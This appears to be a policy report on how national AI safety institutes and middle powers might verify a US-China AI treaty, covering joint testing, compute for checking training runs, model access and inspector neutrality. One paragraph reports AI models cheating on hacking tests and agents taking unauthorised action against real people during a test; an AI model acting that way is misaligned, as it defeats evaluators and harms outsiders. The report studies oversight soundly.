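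Cooperation between them is also at an early stage. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. The Korean side presented its work on red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave, using images or sound as well as text.

Most of these institutes work with AI companies by agreement. In June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country to sign a security partnership with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan (IANS, *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI*, 2026). The two sides will develop tests suited to Korean language and society. The same month, Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of testing the most advanced models (Lee, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026).

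The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover. The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them test models. Its powers also depend on access to the European market, so they would be of little use against a developer that kept a model for its own research or supplied it only to an army.

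South Korea also has a law, in force since January 2026. It requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large AI company. Japan's AI law has no fines. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

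### Testing the same model in ten countries

Since 2024 the institutes have belonged to an international network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then the network had run three joint exercises to check whether testers in different countries would get the same results.

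American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, in November 2024. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was supposed to rely on a given text. Small differences in method affected the scores, as did the techniques testers used to make the model run more efficiently.

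In the second exercise, reported in 2025, testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and ran them in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts dealt with violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Both an AI model and people who spoke the language graded the answers. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and the AI and human graders sometimes disagreed about which answers were harmful.

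That disagreement would matter under a treaty. Suppose a model may go on sale only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. If human graders put the rate at 4% and the AI grader puts it at 6%, the choice of grader decides whether the company can release the model. The two governments would have to agree on such details before anyone ran a test, because afterwards each would favour the method that suited its own companies.

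The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. It covered fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Because testing agents was so new, the institutes focused on whether their methods worked rather than on how the models compared.

No Chinese body took part in any of the three exercises, although Mandarin was one of the test languages. The network has given its members useful practice in agreeing with each other, but it has not resolved any disagreement with Chinese testers. The United States, as a member, has also helped write the network's methods, while China has not.

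### Tests of Chinese models

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several leading Chinese models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking abilities of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of American models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese models performed about as well as American ones released four to seven months earlier. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

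In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the findings a week after the model's release. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, with 41 tasks based on weaknesses in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

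The comparison had limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, and they could run only a few tests on Moonshot's model because of how it was hosted. The simulated network had no defenders. Even so, a team that can assess an unfamiliar Chinese model within a week could be useful to a treaty body.

The testers published all of these results after the companies had released the models, and there is no public sign that a Chinese developer has given a foreign institute a model before release. A treaty that required safety tests before release would depend on such access. Beijing might also question what the tests cover. When CAISI, the American institute, assessed an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported on how heavily the model censored its answers in Chinese and how often people had downloaded it, as well as on its abilities.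 A treaty body would need a narrower list of questions that both governments had accepted.

### What a good test costs

Running a test can be cheap. The AI Security Institute estimated that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with the most expensive models would cost about $850, which even a small institute could afford.

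However, the same institute has warned that tests using little computing can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that the most informative tests may need much more (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An agent that fails to break into a network after an hour of computing may succeed after ten. A treaty would therefore have to specify how much computing each test should use, because a dangerous model could pass a test that used too little.

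Models can also misbehave during testing. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, according to its list of published work. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test. It has since tightened its security. A coalition that tested an unreleased American or Chinese model would have to protect the model from theft and contain it during tests. One serious accident could give either government a reason to withdraw.

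A neutral institute could confirm that a model had passed the agreed tests, but it could not honestly certify that the model was safe. The British institute said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Negotiators would be wise not to ask a tester to certify safety.

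### Enough compute to check, but not to compete

To re-run 300 of the 10,000 segments in a training run of 10^27 calculations, inspectors would need about 29,000 chips for a month. Several middle powers have, or will soon have, computers of roughly that size.

Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, and JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000. Japan plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips for Noetra, a national project to build AI for robots and industry, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In October 2025 South Korea announced plans to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips over several years. Up to 50,000 would go to the government and the rest to companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver.

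The table shows how long the public machines and Noetra's cluster would take to check the run and to do the whole run themselves. The times are based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second for every chip. The newer Japanese and Korean chips should be considerably faster, so the times listed for them are probably too long.

| Computer | Chips | Time to check 300 segments | Time to do the whole run |
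|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 159 days | 14.5 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 36 days | 3.3 years |
| Noetra, Japan (planned) | about 27,500 | 32 days | 2.9 years |
| South Korean government (planned) | up to 50,000 | 17 days | 1.6 years |
| All four together | about 107,000 | 8 days | 9 months |

A coalition could therefore check a very large training run without being able to compete with the company that did it. By mid-2025, the American company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at a single site in Memphis, nearly twice the total in the table.

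The need for checking would grow with the number of runs, though. Twenty checks of this size in a year would keep about 48,000 chips busy all year. The governments that own these machines bought them for other purposes. One check would take almost 9% of the Noetra cluster's annual capacity, and Japanese robot makers might reasonably object to waiting while a Chinese language model was re-run. A coalition would probably have to buy chips specifically for verification or pay for a guaranteed share of someone else's.

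National totals are harder to estimate because companies and governments keep much of their capacity secret. In spring 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. Its data covered at most a fifth of the world total, and companies have added a lot of capacity since.

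In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing sites. Governments would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to invest in 2026 alone. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, the whole European programme is worth about 5% of that. China's reported private AI investment was $12.4 billion in 2025, against almost $286 billion in the United States. These figures are harder to compare because the Chinese one leaves out much of the money that the state directs.

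Some middle powers want to train competitive models anyway. South Korea plans to start a 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion) programme in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The country already gets good results for its size. It produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to figures from its science ministry that Brookings cites. Engineers who have trained large models would make better inspectors, because they know where a developer could hide something. But a country with its own leading AI company would also have a commercial interest in what its inspectors saw.

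### How foreign users lost Mythos

A tester with plenty of staff and computers still needs access to the model. In 2026, the US government twice showed how easily it could take that access away.

Mythos is the most advanced model from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. An early version alarmed governments because it could find serious software flaws without human help. Around the start of June, Anthropic said it was extending access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version for the public (Winter-Levy et al. 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

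On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of its newest model under government pressure. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new American models.

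The second interruption affected the British testers directly. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. One official gave the news outlet Politico a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld a new version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

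The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

If a treaty gave testers 30 days with each model before its release, losing 17 days would leave them with 13. Britain was a close ally, had the best testing institute outside the United States, and had done nothing to provoke the decision, so other middle powers could hardly expect better treatment.

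A tester that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to soften its findings. If it publishes an embarrassing result, the company can withhold its next model, and outsiders may not learn why. This pressure hasn't silenced the British institute, which has published many unwelcome findings about American models. The pressure would be stronger if a bad result could stop a company from selling its product.

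A treaty could remove much of the problem by making the test a condition of release, because a company that withheld its model would then delay its own product. Both governments would have to write this rule into their own laws, since British or European law applies only to companies that do business there. Because a treaty could change companies' incentives in this way, the events of 2026 are weaker evidence about a treaty than about the present arrangements. They do suggest that Washington would insist on examining American companies' models before any outsider did, and Beijing would probably want the same for Chinese ones.

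Access to Chinese models is more limited, because testers see only what companies choose to release. But it is more secure in one respect, because neither a company nor its government can take back copies of an open-weight model that testers have downloaded.

South Korea has responded to the uncertainty by trying to depend less on other countries' models. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that fears about access have sped up the country's work on its own model to defend power grids and other critical systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that middle powers look for leverage at points in the AI supply chain where other countries need them. A Korean model would help defend Korean networks but would not help Korean inspectors examine American or Chinese models.

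### Hiring the inspectors

Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A good AI inspector could expect job offers from the companies under inspection, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives.

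Matching those salaries would be expensive. The British institute's regular budget is £66 million (about $89 million). A hundred senior engineers would cost $50 million at $500,000 each, more than half the budget, and $300 million at $3 million each, more than three times the budget.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, and several of its senior researchers have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some people will take a pay cut for interesting work they think is important, especially if they get to see models before anyone else does. The jobs would be less attractive if the institute kept losing that access.

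An international inspectorate would find recruitment harder. It would want people from countries that both the US and China accepted, which would rule out many of the most experienced engineers because they are American or Chinese. If inspectors had to stay out of AI companies for three years after leaving, a senior engineer could lose $1.5 million or more in pay, and the inspectorate might have to make up the difference. The organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that this rule already drives away expertise.

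A coalition wouldn't need senior AI engineers to count chips or read meters, and middle powers have plenty of electricians and data-centre technicians. Few people can uncover abilities that a model's developer missed or hid, or tell from a failed check whether somebody cheated. A few dozen of them might be enough. National institutes could lend them, but borrowed inspectors would bring the same risk of spying that damaged the UN commission in Iraq.

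## How ties to Washington affect neutrality

Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have many of the testers, engineers and computers that a verification coalition would need, and all four are American allies. Before letting inspectors from these countries into a data centre, Chinese officials would want to know what the four governments had promised the United States. Many of these promises are in published treaties and declarations.

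### Defence, intelligence and export controls

Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, Britain and Canada must treat an armed attack on the United States in Europe or North America as an attack on themselves. Canadian and American officers also run a joint air defence command. South Korea's 1953 defence treaty with the United States and Japan's 1960 treaty let American forces use bases in both countries. The United States would probably want those bases in a war with China over Taiwan.

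Intelligence sharing is a more direct problem for an inspector. In 1946 Britain and the United States signed a secret agreement to exchange almost everything they learned by intercepting foreign communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. Japan and South Korea are not members, but each has an agreement with Washington on protecting shared military secrets.

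China would have to trust Britain to keep AI inspections separate from intelligence work, even though the Five Eyes agreement doesn't require a British inspector to report to American intelligence agencies. Trusting Britain would be harder if the inspector came from its AI Security Institute. When the British government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it announced that the staff would work with the defence ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency.

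The allies also help limit China's access to chip technology. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment, which China's commerce ministry called an abuse of export controls. Britain and Canada added controls on some advanced semiconductor technology in 2024. South Korea has copied less of the American policy, but US rules have restricted its companies' sales of advanced memory to China since December 2024, because the manufacturers use American technology.

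Export controls would give an allied inspector a conflict of interest. A Japanese team counting chips in Chinese data centres would also learn how well Japan's export controls were working. If the team found more Chinese-made chips than expected, Japan might tighten the controls, even if China had complied fully with the AI limit.

### American chips and cloud services

A coalition might re-run training on the public computers that Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea have built or planned, all of which rely on chips from the American company Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the conditions Washington has attached to chip sales have increased Chinese concern about tampering and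 backdoors. Chinese officials might therefore object to sending a valuable model to a Japanese cluster, even if they trusted the people running it.

A coalition could also buy Chinese chips and compare the results, but it might need American permission. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules.

Cloud services are easier to replace. Liu (2026) points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the CLOUD Act, a US law, can reach data outside the United States if it is on American-owned servers. An inspectorate that kept its reports with Amazon or Microsoft would risk an American court demanding them. It could store the reports on its own machines, or encrypt them and keep the keys, at modest cost.

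Dependence also affects how governments behave. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that if the two superpowers restricted access to their best models, a middle power would have to choose a patron and prove that it could be trusted, which it could do by enforcing the patron's export controls and guarding the patron's models. A record of doing so for Washington would reassure Americans who feared leaks, but Beijing would see it as evidence of loyalty to the United States.

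### Two rival groupings

Japan, South Korea and Britain signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025, alongside the United States, Australia, Israel and Singapore (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. India joined in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026), and the EU signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF.

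Canada is not a member of Pax Silica. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have complained that Canada was excluded and that the arrangement isn't binding.

In November 2026 ten countries, including India, signed a declaration in San Francisco that makes the protection of critical technology supply chains "a shared endeavour" (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). According to the Korean news site iNews24, the signatories also include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and they promised to do more to protect AI technology that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. Any inspector would have to keep American secrets, and the promise is compatible with that. However, these countries have not made China a matching promise to protect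 its secrets from Washington.

China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil among the founders. Iran and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 19 August there were 38 members.

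Washington has tried to stop countries from joining both its own AI initiatives and competing ones. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June, warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", as *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reported. In October the department said publicly that countries couldn't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026).

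Kazakhstan is a rare member of both Pax Silica, which it joined in June, and WAICO, whose agreement it signed about three weeks later. It has some relevant experience, since it hosts an IAEA store of reactor fuel that the United States helped to pay for, and China agreed to let the fuel cross its territory. But a Kazakh scholar quoted by Fortune describes the country's position between the two powers as "very precarious". If the United States enforces its policy, fewer countries will have good standing on both sides, and a coalition needs those countries most.

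### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to the American draft letter by opposing "taking sides and camp-based confrontation" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He said countries have the right to choose their partners and called for respect for their digital sovereignty. Chinese officials object to blocs but are also building their own organisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Fortune that Beijing stresses openness largely because it needs to attract other countries, whereas Washington already has a network of allies.

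Official descriptions of WAICO focus on cooperation rather than verification. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and governance, but does not mention inspections. When China became the first member to approve the agreement in November, it said the organisation would focus on practical partnerships and building skills in poorer countries, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

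Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, traces the organisation to a doctrine of digital sovereignty that China submitted to the UN in July. Digital sovereignty usually means a state's right to control the technology inside its borders. A government can use that right to admit inspectors, but the doctrine also gives it an easy justification for refusing them.

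China has also created a body for settling disputes, the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025 with more than 30 founding members. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to join IOMed* (2025) describes China as its initiator and host. Beijing evidently sees value in mediation, at least when it has helped to design the institution. Washington would probably not take a dispute about Chinese AI there.

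Chinese scholars are willing to discuss verification. In November 2026, Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong and other Chinese researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* with Western colleagues (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and infrastructure, and call for research on mechanisms that both countries can trust. But Chinese official suspicion remains strong. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article that accuses the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

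These statements concern blocs, chips and general principles, so they are not direct evidence of whether Beijing would let a third country's inspectors check compliance with an AI limit, though its past behaviour gives some indication.

When governments negotiated the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, China wanted on-site inspections to be hard to approve. Under the final text, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for an inspection. China also resisted using evidence from national technical means, because countries with better satellites and listening posts would have an advantage.

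In April 2020 Australia, an American ally, called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and its prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China then put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, giving trade reasons. But that November its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of grievances that included the call for an inquiry, which it said echoed American attacks. Even so, in January 2021 China admitted a World Health Organization team that included British, Australian and Japanese scientists. They worked with Chinese scientists who had collected most of the data, and six months later China rejected the plan for a second phase.

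The COVID-19 case suggests that Beijing might accept individual experts from US-allied countries on a joint mission with limited powers. It would be much less likely to accept a demand for access from a US-allied government.

### Whether Washington would accept an outside inspector

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A White House adviser repeated the position in early 2026, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. In June, 35 countries signed an American statement that commits them to policies favouring growth over strict regulation, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica,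 told the Financial Times that it would shape an alternative to the UN's digital compact, according to Brussels Report.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about who should set the rules for AI as well as what the rules should be. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, finds that their policy statements conflict over the role of the UN and similar bodies. An inspectorate that reported to the UN would suit Beijing better than Washington.

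American hostility to global governance does not rule out a small panel that checks one agreement between two countries, since such a panel would make no rules for anyone else. Washington might also accept a system run by its allies. Belfield suggests that an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies could become the main site for arms control-style monitoring of advanced AI, but thinks the partnership probably would not invite China to join. China would then have to accept monitoring organised by a group that excluded it.

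Another obstacle is that Washington wants information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would withhold that kind of detail. American officials might accept this in return for the same protection at their own sites, but those who expected to learn more than China did would see it as a loss.

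Washington has a mixed record of accepting inspections under earlier treaties. International inspectors watched the United States destroy its declared chemical weapons, a job it finished in July 2023. But the US law implementing the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Inspecting an AI company's models would raise both concerns, and the company would still be using the models, whereas the Army no longer wanted its nerve gas.

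These statements and precedents don't directly show whether the Trump administration would let, say, Swiss inspectors into an American data centre if China admitted them too. The administration's objections to global rules make a refusal likely, but a president who wanted a deal could describe the inspectors as a way to enforce China's promises.

Some engineers would avoid the question of neutrality by using a device as the verifier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would serve as the trusted third party. A government that rejects international bodies may find this easier to accept, although someone would still have to check the chips for tampering.

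### How a reputation for neutrality changes

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Swiss government said the sanctions were compatible with neutrality because it was not sending troops or weapons. Russia rejected Switzerland as Ukraine's representative, but Russia and Georgia kept using the Swiss diplomats who had represented each country in the other's capital since 2009.

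China's response was also mixed. It stayed away from Switzerland's June 2024 peace conference on Ukraine, to which Russia was not invited, but sent officials to Geneva in May 2025 for trade talks with the Americans. Switzerland had not adopted the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. If it did impose sanctions on China, for instance after an attack on Taiwan, Beijing might well stop accepting Swiss inspectors just when the AI agreement was under the most strain.

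Finland and Sweden changed more deliberately. Finland had hosted the opening of the American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms in 1969, and Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. In December 2023 each signed an agreement giving American forces access to bases, 15 in Finland and 17 in Sweden. By June 2026 both belonged to Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

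Some of Sweden's diplomatic roles survived. In September 2024 North Korea let Swedish diplomats return to Pyongyang, where they look after American interests. Sweden's embassy was the first to return among the Western embassies that had left during the pandemic. In 2025 China agreed to hold trade talks in Stockholm. Neither role gave Swedes access to military secrets.

An AI agreement might last decades, and any member's foreign policy could change in that time. The treaty would need a way to replace a country that one side no longer trusted. It would also need to prevent a superpower from stopping inspections by suddenly objecting to every member. Perhaps the existing inspectors could stay in place until their replacements arrived.

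### What an ally can do

A good reply to the worry about allies is that a British prime minister can call the White House and be taken seriously, while a Swiss or Brazilian leader may have much less influence. In 1963 Harold Macmillan urged President John F. Kennedy to keep trying for a nuclear test ban, and that April they wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The three governments signed a treaty in August. Britain was a nuclear power and a party to the talks, so it had more standing than most middle powers have on AI, but Macmillan's closeness to Kennedy clearly helped.

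Norway, a founding member of NATO, also mediated between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. It later served with Cuba as a guarantor of the talks that led to Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC rebels. However, none of the opposing sides was a rival of NATO, and Norway's reputation hasn't always helped it with China. China froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the imprisoned Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, although the committee doesn't take instructions from the Norwegian government.

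These examples support a role for allies as mediators, but they don't carry over well to inspectors. An inspector has to see things the host would rather hide, whereas a mediator learns mainly what each government chooses to reveal, and either government can stop talking. For example, talks before the 1963 treaty stalled because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow offered no more than three. The three governments then left underground tests out of the ban, so they didn't need inspectors.

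The close contacts that give an ally influence in Washington also make it easier for secrets to get there, as Canadian officials in Vietnam and some UN inspectors in Iraq showed. Employing inspectors through an international body and banning contact with their home governments would help, but neither measure would stop an intelligence service from approaching an inspector who planned to go home and look for a job.

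US allies could still help verify the limits without seeing Chinese secrets. British engineers could write the testing software, try to break the monitoring devices and train other countries' inspectors. Congress might also be more willing to believe a finding of Chinese compliance if British experts had approved the method.

### Three possible line-ups

The table compares three groups by how much each superpower would trust them, what skills they have, and how likely they are to get access. The ratings are judgements based on the ties and precedents above, since neither government has ranked these groups.

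| Line-up | Trust | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US allies alone | Fairly high in Washington, low in Beijing | Highest, especially in testing models | Best for American models, poor for secret Chinese sites |
| Mixed panel, with members chosen by each side | Each side trusts its own choices | Depends on whom they choose | Possible at both, if each host can limit who sees its secrets |
| Singapore, India, Brazil, Switzerland or Gulf states | Moderate, but very different for each country | Good in places, with few specialists in the most advanced models | Uncertain, though better than allies' access to China |

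A group of US allies could start work soonest and would be useful for testing models that are already public, but it has the wrong membership for a treaty with China. Washington would also have less reason than Beijing to worry about leaks, so the two governments would probably want to allow very different amounts of access.

Balance on the mixed panel does more to prevent a biased verdict than to protect secrets, because adding Chinese-leaning members does not reduce the risk that American-leaning members will leak to Washington. Suppose Beijing thinks each American-leaning member has a 40% chance of passing China's secrets to Washington, and Washington has the same fear about each Chinese-leaning member. With one member of each kind, each government faces a 40% risk. With two of each, the risk rises to 64% (1 − 0.6²), just above the 62.5% at which leaks made a deal worthless in the earlier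 example.

The panel could give the sensitive work at each site to the members the host trusted, and show the others only results from instruments that both governments had checked. At a Chinese site, for example, a Brazilian member might handle the equipment while a Japanese member saw only a green or red light. The instruments would then have to detect cheating even if the Brazilian member wanted to help China hide it.

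The two governments could also choose members by striking names from a list of volunteers instead of nominating friendly countries. If twelve countries volunteered and each government secretly struck out four, at least four would remain. Those countries might not be either government's first choice, but the panel would avoid the split that paralysed the Korean armistice commission.

Less aligned countries have tried to broker verification before. In April 1962, eight non-aligned states at the Geneva disarmament talks, including Brazil, India and Sweden, proposed that an international commission of scientists assess suspicious seismic events and visit the countries concerned. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal as a basis for negotiation because it understood that visits would be by invitation. The United States and Britain wanted visits to be compulsory, and the commission's neutrality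 couldn't settle that disagreement.

The countries usually suggested for such a group are not equally neutral. Singapore was among the first signatories of Pax Silica but also has close ties to China. India has signed both American-led declarations, and its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their disputed border in 2020, leaving at least 24 dead. Beijing would have reason to object to Indian inspectors near a military data centre. Brazil belongs to WAICO, which could reassure Beijing but might worry Washington. Switzerland has a major public AI computer and no military alliance, but it depends on Nvidia for its chips.

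The Gulf states have money and links to both China and the United States, but the United States has military bases in the region and has already used its control of chips to influence their choices. TechRound reports that the Emirati AI company G42 had to give up Chinese hardware to partner with Microsoft. Ahmad Shadid, an AI entrepreneur it interviewed, described the region's neutrality as real but "built on access to US chip infrastructure".

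The UAE has proposed something close to a verification service. Its platform would show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The technology might help check an AI limit, but the UAE offered it to Pax Silica to account for American chips, and Beijing would probably see it as a tool for enforcing American export controls.

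Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil seem the most promising core of an on-site inspection team, with allied experts helping from outside. The three would need years of training and a large budget to match the British institute's skill. Chinese and American negotiators would also have to accept each country separately, because countries that share a label such as "non-aligned" differ in too many ways.

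### Pressing for a deal and policing it

Some advocates want middle powers to force the superpowers into an agreement. A 2025 proposal describes a coalition that would try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions, embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence before an attack.

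The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union has about 17% of output and 6% of population, and India about 4% and 18%, so together they would roughly meet both thresholds. The idea is somewhat plausible because middle powers provide essential parts of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

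This coalition would be a poor inspector because its members would also impose the penalties. An inspector who learned that a Chinese data centre depended on a certain imported cooling pump would have found an ideal target for sanctions. If members also claimed the right to attack first, they could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Iran has raised the same objection to inspections of its nuclear sites.

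The coalition's verdicts would also be hard to trust. If a member believes that missing a real violation would be 99 times as bad as making a false accusation, it should accuse a country whenever it thinks the chance of a violation is above 1%. A government that thinks AI could kill everyone might sincerely use an even lower threshold, but Washington and Beijing would not agree to be judged by it. Other members might have the opposite bias, because an embargo would hurt their exporters. South Korea, for example, might hesitate to report a violation if the penalty would end its memory-chip sales to China.

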